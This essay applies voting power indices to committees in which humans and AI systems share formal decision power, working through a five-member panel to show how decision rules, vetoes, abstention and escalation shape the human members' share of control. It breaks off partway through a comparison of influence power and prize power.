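# Voting power indices as measures of human control in committees with AI members

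## Decision rules, coalitions and decisive votes

A voting power index measures how much influence a decision rule gives to one member of a committee, council or parliament. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, credit the first scientific study of the subject to Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, who published it in 1946. The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954, and the American jurist John Banzhaf reinvented much of Penrose's work in 1965 without knowing of it. Scholars have since studied voting power in the US Electoral College, the Council of the European Union, the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund.

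The members of those bodies are people, or states and parties that act through people. A hybrid body is a committee, board or approval procedure in which both humans and AI systems have a formal say. If an index can score every member of such a body, it may be possible to turn the scores into a human share, a single number for how much of the body's decision power its human members hold.

### Why anyone wants to measure a human share

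Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way for people to lose control without any AI system seizing it. On their account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because all three need human labour and thought to run. As AI systems take over that labour and thought, economies, cultures and states stop needing people, and people's votes and purchases influence them less. The part relevant to committees is their description of government, in which elections continue and politicians still formally take the decisions, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

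Kulveit and his colleagues want ways to detect this drift, and one metric they suggest is the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. That is easy to count when one manager or one program decides alone, but "primarily" needs a definition when a committee of people and AI systems decides by vote. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) repeats the worry that people could keep formal authority after losing their effective influence, and places human agency on a scale from 0 to 1. It offers the scale only as a conceptual shorthand and leaves open how influence is distributed among people, whereas a power index would at least come with a method of calculation.

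Other writers ask whether AI systems should have votes at all. Lebrun, in *The Artificial Voter*, starts from the premise that the idea should not be ruled out categorically, since people already accept the judgement of narrow AI systems in aviation safety and medical diagnosis. An AI voter might process more information than a human, avoid some cognitive biases, or speak for interests that elections neglect, such as those of future generations. Lebrun weighs these possible benefits against the risk of manipulation, the threat to self-rule, and the demand that citizens be able to revoke a decision-maker's authority and get reasons from it.

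A different argument starts from the AI system's own interests. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI system with a cognitive make-up like an ordinary adult's, who would seem to have much the same interest in political participation as anyone else but has no vote. If such a system existed, a body with a human share of 100% might be wronging it, so a high human share is not automatically good. Whichever side is right, it is hard to judge whether an AI system should have a seat without knowing how much power the seat gives it.

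### A rule as a list of coalitions

The worked example throughout is a five-member panel of three humans, H1, H2 and H3, and two AI systems, A1 and A2. Each member votes yes or no on a proposal, nobody abstains, and the proposal passes if at least three members vote yes.

Five members who each vote yes or no can produce $2^5 = 32$ combinations of votes. A decision rule determines which of these combinations pass the proposal and which defeat it. Felsenthal and Machover require only that a unanimous yes passes the proposal, that a unanimous no defeats it, and that an extra yes vote never turns a success into a failure.

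The same rule can be written as a list of winning coalitions, the sets of members whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal. The members of a coalition need not have agreed on anything, or even know how the others voted. The panel has 16 winning coalitions: ten with three members, five with four, and the full panel. Because an extra yes vote never makes a proposal fail, it is enough to list the minimal winning coalitions, those that stop winning when any member leaves. On the panel, these are the ten trios.

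| Members of the trio | Number of such trios |
|---|---|
| Three humans | 1 |
| Two humans and one AI system | 6 |
| One human and both AI systems | 3 |

If one of the last three trios votes yes and the other two members vote no, the panel adopts a proposal that most of its human members opposed. The three humans can pass any proposal they agree on, but A1 and A2 need at least one human vote because there are only two of them.

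A vote is decisive if changing it alone would change the outcome. On the panel, a member's vote is decisive exactly when the other four split two against two. If H1 and H2 vote yes and A1 and A2 vote no, H3's vote is decisive. If H1, H2 and A1 all vote yes, the proposal passes however H3 votes. The Penrose–Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices both measure how often a member's vote is decisive, the first over sets of members and the second over the orders in which members might join a coalition.

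### Weights, quotas and vetoes

Many bodies give their members unequal numbers of votes. The usual notation lists the quota, which is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass, followed by each member's weight, which is the number of votes that member has. The five-seat panel is written [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1].

A member's power can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Under the rule [51; 49, 49, 2], three members hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. No member can pass a proposal alone, but any two can, because the two large members together have 98 votes and either of them has exactly 51 with the small member. The same coalitions win under [2; 1, 1, 1], where three people have one vote each and decide by simple majority. In both cases, each member's vote is decisive when the other two disagree. If humans hold the two blocks of 49 votes and an AI system holds the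 other 2, the humans have 98% of the votes, but the AI system is one of three equally powerful members. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017) opens with a council of the same kind, whose members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes.

In the extreme case, a member's vote can never change the outcome. From 1958 to 1972 the main voting rule of the Council of Ministers, in what is now the European Union, was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], with Luxembourg holding the weight of 1. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the yes votes of the other five members added up to exactly 11, one short of the quota. That was impossible because their weights were all even. Felsenthal and Machover call such a powerless member a dummy. If a hybrid body used this rule and gave a human Luxembourg's seat, that human's vote could never affect a decision. *On the Likelihood of Dummy players in Weighted Majority Games* finds that the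 probability of a powerless member is surprisingly high in small weighted bodies.

A member with a veto, whose consent is needed for anything to pass, belongs to every winning coalition. In the UN Security Council, a resolution needs nine yes votes from fifteen members and no objection from any of the five permanent members. Leaving abstentions aside, Napel writes this rule as [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, …, 1], with ten 1s. The five permanent members have 35 votes between them and need four more members to reach the quota of 39. If one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen members have only 38 votes. France can therefore defeat a resolution by itself, but to pass one it needs eight other members, including the other four permanent ones.

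Some decision rules cannot be expressed as weighted voting, and hybrid bodies can easily end up with one. Suppose the panel changes its charter so that a proposal needs at least two of the three humans and at least one of the two AI systems. No set of weights reproduces this rule. The coalitions {H1, H2, A1} and {H1, H3, A2} both pass proposals, so each would have to reach the quota, and their combined weight would be at least twice the quota. Swapping A1 and H3 between them gives {H1, H2, H3} and {H1, A1, A2}, which have the same combined weight. Both of these lose, because the first has no AI support and the second has only one human, so their combined weight would also have to be less than twice the quota, which is a contradiction.

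Napel uses a trade of this sort to prove the same thing about a six-member rule, and gives the US federal legislative process and the procedure for amending the Canadian constitution as practical examples. The amended panel has no voting weights, so the human share can't be found by adding up votes. The indices can still be calculated, because they need only the list of winning coalitions.

### What "a priori" means

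A measure of voting power is a priori if it depends only on the decision rule and ignores the members' known preferences and habits. Felsenthal and Machover illustrate this with the EU Council's 1995 rule, which gave ten votes each to Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Nobody expected these four states to have equal influence in practice, since that also depends on diplomatic skill, political weight and how much each government cares about a bill. The designers equalized only the part of each state's power that comes from the rule itself. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which is "a formal rather than empirical equality".

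To isolate that part, the analyst ignores everything except the decision rule. Without information about who tends to agree with whom, there is no reason to think one division of the votes more likely than another, so the Penrose–Banzhaf calculation treats all 32 divisions of the panel as equally probable, as if every member tossed a fair coin. This assumption is meant for studying the rule, not for forecasting behaviour. Felsenthal and Machover say that such measures are mainly prescriptive, intended to help people design and assess constitutions.

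A priori indices have practical advantages for a hybrid body. Whoever drafts the charter can calculate them before the body first meets, when there is no voting record. Two observers who disagree about how trustworthy A1 is will still get the same figure from the same rule. If a supplier replaces the model behind A1, the old voting record becomes doubtful evidence about the new member, but the figure stays the same because A1 belongs to the same winning coalitions. Once a record builds up, the gap between the a priori figure and the observed behaviour roughly measures the effect of the members' actual preferences and relationships.

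An analysis based only on the decision rule ignores factors that may matter more, such as two AI members running on the same model and nearly always voting alike.

### Member, gate or adviser

An AI system can enter a decision in three ways, and each has a different effect on the list of winning coalitions.

An AI member can have a vote, like A1 and A2. Company law mostly forbids this on boards of directors. The law firm Freshfields advises that an AI system cannot formally serve as a board member in most European jurisdictions and that this is unlikely to change soon. Kelley's *Codifying Command* (2026) likewise finds that statutes confine AI systems to non-voting functions, and argues that corporate law should come to recognise them as participants that complement human directors.

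Shareholder votes raise a different difficulty, because a person may own a vote that an AI casts. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) considers AI systems that would represent small investors, whose holdings are too small to justify the hours needed to study the voting papers. The decision rule does not determine whether to count such a vote as human or AI, so anyone who calculates the human share of voting power has to choose and defend the choice.

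An AI system can also have the power to block a proposal without having a vote. Vital, a program used by the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures in its investment decisions, seems to have worked like this. According to *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (2024), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Hong Kong law did not permit Vital to be a voting director, but the board agreed to make no positive investment decision without its corroboration. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* says that Vital did have voting rights. The Harvard account is more convincing because it gives the legal obstacle and quotes the firm's managing director. The difference affects any calculation of voting power, because one vote among several would put Vital in some winning coalitions, while the board's agreement, if the directors kept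 to it, put Vital in all of them. The formal voting rule in the company's articles would not show either arrangement.

AI systems on committees are most often advisers without a vote. In 2024, International Holding Company of Abu Dhabi appointed Aiden Insight, an AI system, as a non-voting observer on its board, and the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales gave its board a virtual adviser named Alice Ing. Adding such an adviser to a losing coalition never makes it a winning one, so the adviser scores zero on every a priori index, however often the directors follow its advice.

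That zero correctly describes the voting rule but may be badly misleading as a measure of control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who receives messages from an AI system and is free to act on them or not. It measures the person's loss by comparing what they could have achieved without the system, judged by their original goals, with what they can expect to achieve with it. Under the model's assumptions, the outcome that the person can guarantee by their own choices gets worse as the channel's influence grows, even if their goals never change and nobody takes any decision away from them.

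The same problem applies to members who do vote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents, and that some of these teams may produce work that departs from human values. Such a team can occupy a single committee seat. H1 may come to the panel with an AI assistant's recommendation and follow it every time, and the decision rule will still count H1's vote as human.

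## How often one vote changes the outcome: the Penrose–Banzhaf index

A member's Penrose–Banzhaf power is the probability that the member's vote determines the outcome when every other member votes yes or no by a fair, independent coin toss. It equals the fraction of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which the member's vote determines the outcome.

### Counting decisive votes

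For example, H1 sits on the five-seat panel under its original three-vote rule. The other four members can vote yes or no in $2^4 = 16$ ways.

| Yes votes among the other four | Number of ways | Result if H1 votes no | Result if H1 votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | fails | fails |
| 1 | 4 | fails | fails |
| 2 | 6 | fails | passes |
| 3 | 4 | passes | passes |
| 4 | 1 | passes | passes |

H1's vote is decisive in 6 of the 16 cases, which gives a power of 6/16 = 0.375. The other members, human and AI, have the same power because each also has one vote.

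For the general formula, let $v(S) = 1$ if the coalition $S$ wins and $v(S) = 0$ if it loses. In a body $N$ with $n$ members, the power of member $i$ is

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

The sum runs over every coalition of the other members. The bracket equals 1 when adding $i$ turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and 0 otherwise. There are $2^{n-1}$ coalitions of the other members, so dividing by that number turns the count into a probability. Napel notes that a quicker way to get the count is to subtract the number of winning coalitions without the member from the number with the member. H1 belongs to 11 of the panel's 16 winning coalitions, so the count is 11 − 5 = 6.

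The amended charter requires yes votes from at least two humans and at least one AI system. H1's vote is decisive when exactly one of H2 and H3 votes yes (two ways) and at least one AI system votes yes (three ways), which happens in 6 of 16 cases. A1's vote is decisive when A2 votes no and at least two humans vote yes, which happens in 4 of 16 cases. The amendment cuts each AI member's power from 0.375 to 0.25 and leaves each human's at 0.375.

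Adding seats usually lowers everyone's power. Three humans deciding alone by simple majority each have a power of 0.5, since each person's vote is decisive whenever the other two disagree. Adding A1 and A2 lowers this to 0.375. With two more AI members and a quota of four out of seven, it falls to 20/64, or about 0.31.

### Being decisive and being on the winning side

In 1946, Penrose measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeded one half, according to *Voting Power Measurement*, a history by Felsenthal and Machover (2004). He stated without proof that this excess is half the probability that the voter is decisive.

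The proof is short. With probability $\psi_i$ the member's vote is decisive, and the member is then certain to be on the winning side. With probability $1 - \psi_i$ the other members have already settled the outcome, and the member's own coin toss matches it half the time. The chance of being on the winning side, $r_i$, is therefore

$$r_i = \psi_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \psi_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\psi_i.$$

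Each member of the panel is on the winning side with probability 0.5 + 0.1875 = 0.6875. H1, for example, is on the winning side in 22 of the 32 possible combinations of votes, which confirms this. In a 1952 book, Penrose doubled his measure, which made it equal to $\psi_i$.

The ½ in this equation is luck. If every member voted by coin toss, even Luxembourg, which was powerless under the old rule of the Council of Ministers, would have got the result it voted for half the time. The political theorist Brian Barry wrote in 1980 that "success = luck + decisiveness". In the coin-toss case, luck is ½ and Barry's decisiveness is ½$\psi_i$. Felsenthal and Machover find it ironic that Barry dismissed the Banzhaf index as a gimmick in the same paper, then arrived at Penrose's original measure without recognising it. The political scientist Douglas Rae had reached the same idea in 1969 by starting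 from success, when he looked for the voting rule that would make people's votes agree with the outcome as often as possible.

It is easy to confuse success with influence when reading records of a hybrid body's decisions. Suppose an audit finds that the human members got the decision they voted for in 95% of cases. That measures success and is compatible with almost any amount of influence. If all five members of a panel vote the same way every time, each human is on the winning side in every case, but no human vote is decisive because the other four votes are enough. Penrose's equation doesn't apply to such a record, since it assumes that a member's vote is a fair coin toss, independent of the other votes.

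### Three people with different problems

Penrose wanted to know how many votes each country should have in a world assembly. He supposed that each nation's representative would vote as the majority at home wished. In a country with $n$ voters, where $n$ is large, a single voter is decisive at home with probability about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. In a country with four times as many voters, each has half the chance of being decisive, so their representative needs twice the power in the assembly to make up for it. Penrose concluded that a representative's power should be proportional to the square root of the number of voters represented. Felsenthal and Machover suggest that his work was forgotten partly because the Cold War ended hopes that the new United Nations would grow into a world government.

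Banzhaf came to the subject through American constitutional law. In the early 1960s the US Supreme Court had ruled that each person's vote should be worth as nearly as possible the same as any other's. One way to comply was weighted voting, which gives the representatives of larger districts more votes. Banzhaf argued in 1965 that this fails because votes are not the same as power, and he proposed counting the combinations in which a legislator could change the outcome. At first he said he was making no assumption about how likely each combination was, which left him with no reason to count them all equally. He gave a reason in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf 1968), where he assumed a priori that all combinations are equally likely.

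The 1968 article applied the method to American presidential elections. The first step was to calculate by computer how often each state's bloc of electoral votes would be decisive, and the second was to work out how often one resident's vote would decide which way the state's bloc went. By this measure, a voter in New York State had 3.312 times the voting power of a citizen elsewhere in the country, although the usual complaint had been that the system favours small states.

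Banzhaf expected critics to object that the measure depends on a few close votes that rarely happen. He replied that engineers measure the strength of a rope at its breaking point. New York's highest court accepted his standard in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*. It required county boards to support their weighted voting plans with computer analyses, and it held that the test was each legislator's theoretical power, regardless of their influence in practice. The approach did not last in American law, because the Supreme Court later rejected weighted voting in favour of districts of equal size. In *Iannucci*, though, a court did require a body to calculate its members' power from the voting rule alone, as a regulator would if it wanted the same figures from a hybrid board.

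The sociologist James Coleman objected that Shapley and Shubik had treated power as a share of a prize that the winners divide, whereas most committees decide whether to do something, and the consequences can't be divided among those who voted for it. His *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) instead examined members' power to start or stop action and the body's own power to act. He published a fuller version in 1971, apparently without knowing of Banzhaf's work.

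### Preventing action and initiating it

Coleman's measure of a body's power to act is the proportion of vote combinations that pass a proposal. If $\omega$ is the number of winning coalitions, this is

$$A = \frac{\omega}{2^n}.$$

The panel has $A$ = 16/32 = 0.5 under majority rule and 1/32 under unanimity. If abstentions are ignored, the present UN Security Council has 848 winning coalitions out of 32,768, so $A$ is about 0.026. Coleman found that the Council's original rules left it almost unable to act and that enlarging it reduced its power to act further.

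He then split each member's power in two. The power to prevent action is the probability that a member's vote is decisive, given that the proposal passes. The power to initiate action is the probability that it is decisive, given that the proposal fails. In terms of the Penrose–Banzhaf power, they are

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\psi_i}{2A}, \qquad \gamma_i^* = \frac{\psi_i}{2(1-A)}.$$

Each of H1's six decisive cases on the panel gives one combination that passes, with H1 voting yes, and one that fails, with H1 voting no. H1's power to prevent is therefore 6 out of the 16 combinations that pass, and the power to initiate is 6 out of the 16 that fail. The two are equal because the panel passes exactly half of all combinations, and they differ under rules that pass more or fewer than half.

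| Rule for the panel | Member | Penrose–Banzhaf power | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | Any | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Two humans and one AI system | Human | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Two humans and one AI system | AI system | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.2 |
| Unanimity | Any | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.032 |

Napel calls Coleman's versions inessential rescalings of the same index. That is right as long as the rule stays the same, because dividing every member's power by the same number doesn't change how the members compare. Felsenthal and Machover object that Coleman's measures contain extra information, because the Penrose–Banzhaf powers alone don't determine $A$. The panel's amended charter supports their objection. The amendment makes H1 better placed to stop proposals and worse placed to get them passed, which is an improvement for a body whose human members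 are there mainly to stop harmful actions. H1's Penrose–Banzhaf power doesn't reflect this improvement, since it stays at 0.375.

### What rescaling hides

The members' Penrose–Banzhaf powers rarely add up to one. On the panel they add up to 1.875. Many writers therefore divide each member's power by the total, which gives the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\psi_i}{\sum_{j \in N} \psi_j}.$$

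Five members with equal roles always score 0.2 each on this index, because it rescales scores to sum to 1. This holds both under majority rule, where each member's vote is decisive in 6 of 16 cases, and under unanimity, where it is decisive in 1 of 16. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979), Dubey and Shapley remarked that this rescaling is "not as innocent as it seems" and recommended dividing the number of decisive cases by $2^{n-1}$ instead. Felsenthal and Machover report that most users of the index ignored the advice.

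Normalised scores can mislead when used to compare two rules. Felsenthal and Machover illustrate this with the rules [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] and [3; 1, 1, 1, 1]. Applied to a committee of three humans and an AI adviser, the first rule requires all three humans to agree and gives the adviser no vote. The second gives the adviser a vote and keeps the quota at three.

| Each human's score | AI as adviser | AI with a vote |
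|---|---|---|
| Normalised index | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Penrose–Banzhaf power | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Power to prevent | 1 | 3/5 |
| Power to initiate | 1/7 | 3/11 |

Each human's vote is decisive more often than before, because a human who wants a proposal to pass no longer needs both of the others. The normalised index nevertheless suggests that each human has lost power to the AI system. The humans have lost the ability to block a proposal alone. Whether the change is good for human control depends on whether the body exists to get things done or to stop them, and the normalised index does not help answer that question.

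In a second example, one member takes over another's seat. Suppose an AI system holds the 6 votes under the rule [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] and acquires one of the single-vote seats, so that the rule becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Its power rises from 33/64 to 34/64, but its normalised score falls slightly, from 11/23 (0.478) to 17/36 (0.472), because the remaining members together gain more than it does. Felsenthal and Machover concluded in 1995 that an index with this defect was unfit for use. Three years later they changed their minds, and they now regard the fall as a real fact about relative power, harmless as long as nobody mistakes it for a loss of influence. Anyone who monitored the AI system by its normalised score alone would record a small decline when it acquired the extra vote.

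### Abstaining, escalating and ranking

The formula so far allows each member two choices and the committee two possible outcomes. Committees often allow more, and AI members may well use the extra choices. An AI member can abstain when its confidence is low, pass a hard case to a person, or rank several options instead of approving one.

Abstention matters even in standard examples such as the Security Council, where a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. Abstaining therefore has a different effect from voting yes or no. Felsenthal and Machover found that almost all writers on voting power had misstated this rule. In the late 1990s they developed an analysis of games with three choices, which they extended in *The Measurement of Voting Power* to a general treatment of rules that allow abstention.

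H1's power on the panel depends on how the voting rule treats abstentions. If each of the other four members votes yes, votes no or abstains with equal probability, there are $3^4 = 81$ equally likely combinations. If a proposal still needs three yes votes, H1 can change the outcome when exactly two of the others vote yes. This happens in 24 combinations, so H1's power is 24/81, or 0.296. If a proposal instead needs more yes votes than no votes, H1 can change the outcome when the others are tied (19 combinations) or when yes leads by one (16 combinations), so H1's power is 35/81, or 0.432. Under the first rule, an AI member that abstains because it is unsure has the same effect as one that votes no.

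Escalation differs from abstention because it changes who decides. Suppose A1 and A2 can each vote yes, vote no or escalate, and that a single escalation hands the proposal to the three humans, who decide by majority. Each human then has a power of 1/2 if either system escalates and 3/8 if neither does. If each system escalates with probability $e$, independently of the other, a human's power is

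$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{8}(1-e)^2,$$

and an AI member's power is $\tfrac{3}{8}(1-e)$, since A1 has no effect once A2 has escalated. Treating the three choices as equally likely gives each human 0.444 and each AI system 0.25. If the systems escalate only 5% of the time, the figures are 0.387 and 0.356, which is close to the panel without escalation.

The equal-chances assumption is much harder to defend for escalation than for yes and no. Any proposal can be reworded so that yes becomes no, which is a reason to treat the two alike, but no rewording turns a vote into an escalation. How often a system escalates depends on a threshold that its developer or operator sets. A charter that relies on escalation to protect human control should state a minimum escalation rate or list the cases that must go to the humans, because otherwise the humans' power depends on a setting outside the decision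 rule.

Other extensions cover graded votes, in which members choose among several levels of approval. These would suit an AI system that scores each proposal. When the options have no natural order, as with job candidates, the result depends heavily on the voting method. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) gives the example of a hiring committee with groups of 6, 5 and 3 members choosing among five candidates. With the members' preferences held fixed, a different candidate wins under each of five common voting methods.

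Kurz and colleagues' index extends the Penrose–Banzhaf idea to votes with more than two options. It measures how often the winner changes when one member's ranking of the options is replaced with a different random one, assuming that every member's ranking is random and all rankings are equally likely. They divide this frequency by the frequency for a dictator, so a dictator scores 1 and a powerless member scores 0. With two options, the result is the Penrose–Banzhaf power. They admit that the evidence for equally likely rankings is limited, and they assume that members vote sincerely.

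When three groups with 6, 5 and 3 seats each vote as a bloc on a yes/no proposal, any two have a majority, so each group has a power of 1/2. If they instead choose among three candidates by plurality, where the candidate with the most votes wins, the largest group's favourite wins unless the other two share a favourite. That happens one time in three, so the largest group has a power of 2/3. A smaller group's change of favourite matters only if its old or new choice is also the other small group's favourite (probability 2/3) and the largest group prefers a different candidate from that one (probability 2/3), so each smaller group has a power of 4/9. If an AI system controlled the six seats, moving from yes/no proposals to shortlists of three would raise its power by a third with no change in seats.

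## Power as a share: the Shapley–Shubik index and the prize interpretation

Shapley and Shubik (1954) introduced their index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. A member's index is the share of all orderings of the members in which that member turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. The Penrose–Banzhaf calculation treats a coalition as a set of yes votes, regardless of the order in which members joined it.

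### Counting orderings

Suppose a purchasing committee has a human chair, H1, with two votes, and two AI systems, A1 and A2, with one vote each. A proposal needs three votes to pass, so the voting rule is written [3; 2, 1, 1]. The chair can pass a proposal with either AI system, but the two AI systems cannot pass one without the chair. If the members declare their support one at a time, the pivot is the member whose votes bring the total to three.

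| Order of joining | Running total | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
| H1, A1, A2 | 2, 3, 4 | A1 |
| H1, A2, A1 | 2, 3, 4 | A2 |
| A1, H1, A2 | 1, 3, 4 | H1 |
| A2, H1, A1 | 1, 3, 4 | H1 |
| A1, A2, H1 | 1, 2, 4 | H1 |
| A2, A1, H1 | 1, 2, 4 | H1 |

H1 is the pivot in four of the six orderings and scores 2/3. Each AI system is the pivot once and scores 1/6.

Listing orderings soon becomes impractical, since five members already have 120 of them. It is quicker to group the orderings by who comes before the pivot. If the members of a coalition $S$, numbering $s$, all come before member $i$ and everyone else comes after, there are $s!$ ways to arrange the members before $i$ and $(n-s-1)!$ ways to arrange those after. The index is therefore

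$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

For H1, the coalitions {A1} and {A2} contribute 1/6 each and {A1, A2} contributes 1/3, which gives 2/3 again.

The bracketed term in the Shapley–Shubik formula is the same as in the Penrose–Banzhaf formula, and only the weights differ. H1's vote is decisive for three of the four combinations of the AI systems' votes, and A1's only when H1 votes yes and A2 votes no. The Penrose–Banzhaf powers of H1, A1 and A2 are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, or 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 after normalising. On a five-member panel, the Shapley–Shubik formula gives a weight of 1/5 to the case where none of the other four members has joined and 1/30 to each case where two have. There are six such pairs, so their weights also add up to 1/5, as do the weights for every other coalition size.

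The choice of weights makes little difference under some rules. Under the five-seat panel's amended charter, which requires two humans and one AI system, each human scores 7/30 (0.233) and each AI system 3/20 (0.15), compared with 0.231 and 0.154 on the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index. The choice matters much more in the UN Security Council. Leaving abstentions aside, a permanent member has about 10 times the Penrose–Banzhaf power of an elected member, but about 105 times the Shapley–Shubik score. The two indices could therefore give very different estimates of how much a veto adds to a human's power.

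The order in which members support a proposal can matter even when the committee counts all the votes at once. Napel explains that supporters often come forward one by one, the most enthusiastic first. The pivot is then the least enthusiastic member whose support the others need, and can demand changes to the proposal in return. The idea of a pivot also fits committees that choose a point on a scale. If the five panel members each have a preferred spending limit and decide by majority, the middle preference beats every alternative. If their preferences are independent draws from the same distribution, each member's Shapley–Shubik score of 1/5 is the chance that the committee adopts that member's preferred limit.

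### The conditions behind the formula

Napel reports that the game theorist Pradeep Dubey characterised the index in 1975 by four conditions, which no other index satisfies together:

- Anonymity: a member's score depends on the member's role under the rule, so an AI system and a human in interchangeable seats score the same.
- Null player: a member whose vote never matters scores zero.
- Transfer: for any two rules with the same members, a member's scores under the two rules add up to the same total as that member's scores under two combined rules, one that passes a proposal when either original rule would and one that passes it only when both would.
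- Efficiency: the members' scores add up to one.

The purchasing committee illustrates the transfer condition. Suppose rule X passes a proposal whenever H1 and A1 both vote yes, and rule Y does the same for H1 and A2. A proposal passes under at least one of these rules exactly when it passes under [3; 2, 1, 1], and it passes under both exactly when everyone votes yes. The other three conditions determine the scores under X, Y and unanimity. By transfer, each member's score in the committee is the sum of their scores under X and Y minus their score under unanimity.

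| Rule | H1 | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: H1 and A1 must agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Y: H1 and A2 must agree | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both X and Y: unanimity | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Either X or Y: the committee's rule | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The last row is the sum of the first two minus the third.

The Penrose–Banzhaf power also satisfies anonymity, null player and transfer. Dubey and Shapley showed in 1979 that these three axioms single it out if efficiency is replaced by the requirement that the members' powers sum to the number of decisive cases divided by $2^{n-1}$. On the purchasing committee, the two indices differ only because the unanimity row changes from 1/3 to 1/4. Under unanimity, a member's vote is decisive only if both of the others vote yes, which is one case in four. Repeating the subtraction gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

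Felsenthal and Machover point out that Shapley and Shubik were wrong to claim in 1954 that any way of assigning power in a committee other than their index would lead to logical inconsistency. The proof that Shapley and Shubik cited, from Shapley's 1953 work on cooperative games, depends on adding games together, but the sum of two voting rules may not be a voting rule. It can give a coalition a value of 2, while a voting rule allows only 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Dubey's transfer condition repairs the proof, but Felsenthal and Machover do not find the condition compelling as a requirement for voting power. Efficiency is also an assumption. The scores add up to one under every rule by definition, however much or little the members can achieve.

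### Coin tosses or a shared probability

Philip Straffin's *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices* (1977) showed that both indices can measure the probability that a member's vote is decisive, each under a different assumption about how members vote. Braham and Steffen's *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power* (2002) sets out his two assumptions as follows.

Under independence, each member's probability of voting yes is drawn separately and uniformly from 0 to 1. On average, each member votes yes half the time, so the votes are equivalent to independent fair coin tosses, which give the Penrose–Banzhaf power.

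Under homogeneity, all members vote yes with the same probability $p$, which varies from proposal to proposal. Once $p$ is fixed they vote independently. H1's vote is decisive unless both AI systems vote no, which has probability $1-(1-p)^2$. A1's vote is decisive if H1 votes yes and A2 votes no, which has probability $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $p$ gives

$$\int_0^1 \big[1-(1-p)^2\big]\,dp = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

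These are the Shapley–Shubik scores. Averaging over $p$ produces them under every rule, because the average of $p^s(1-p)^{n-s-1}$ is the weight in the Shapley–Shubik formula.

A shared $p$ suits members who decide separately but judge proposals by similar standards, so that each proposal appeals about equally to all of them. Their votes then tend to go the same way, and the purchasing committee would be unanimous half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if each member tossed a coin.

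Felsenthal and Machover accept that Straffin's method makes the Shapley–Shubik index a measure of influence. They deny that the measure is a priori, because it assumes that members share one probability of voting yes and so behave like clones, which the decision rule does not imply. Braham and Steffen reply that every probability calculation needs some assumption about how members' votes relate, even if the assumption is that they are unrelated. Someone who knows nothing about the members would naturally treat their votes as independent coin tosses, but it would be odd to keep doing so after learning that they all follow one policy manual. Straffin also allowed for intermediate cases, in which members form groups and each group has its own shared probability. Braham and Steffen show that a member with fewer votes can then have more power than a member with more.

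Others have kept the votes independent and changed how often members vote yes. In *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues studied voting weights for Ontario County, New York, whose board is subject to the *Iannucci* ruling. For motions that need three-quarters of the votes, the weights that best matched Banzhaf power to population gave the town of Victor 26.5% of the votes, and therefore a veto, although it has only 14.1% of the population. They propose assuming that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the quota, which makes close votes common.

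That idea suits large weighted bodies better than small committees. The purchasing committee has the same winning coalitions whether the quota is 60% or 70% of the votes, but H1's score would be 0.84 at 60% and 0.91 at 70%. The panel's amended charter has no weights, so it has no quota to use.

### Influence and prizes

Felsenthal and Machover, with William Zwicker, argued in 1998 that writers on voting power had confused two ideas. Influence power, or I-power, is a member's power to affect whether a proposal passes. Prize power, or P-power, is the share of a fixed prize that a member can expect to win by joining the winning side.

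| | Influence power | Prize power |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a vote | The proposal passes or fails | The winning side divides a prize |
| What members care about | The content of the proposal | Their own share |
| Who feels the effects | Everyone the decision touches | The winners |
| Secret ballots | No obstacle | Nobody can check that partners kept a deal |
| Basic measure | A probability | A share of a total |

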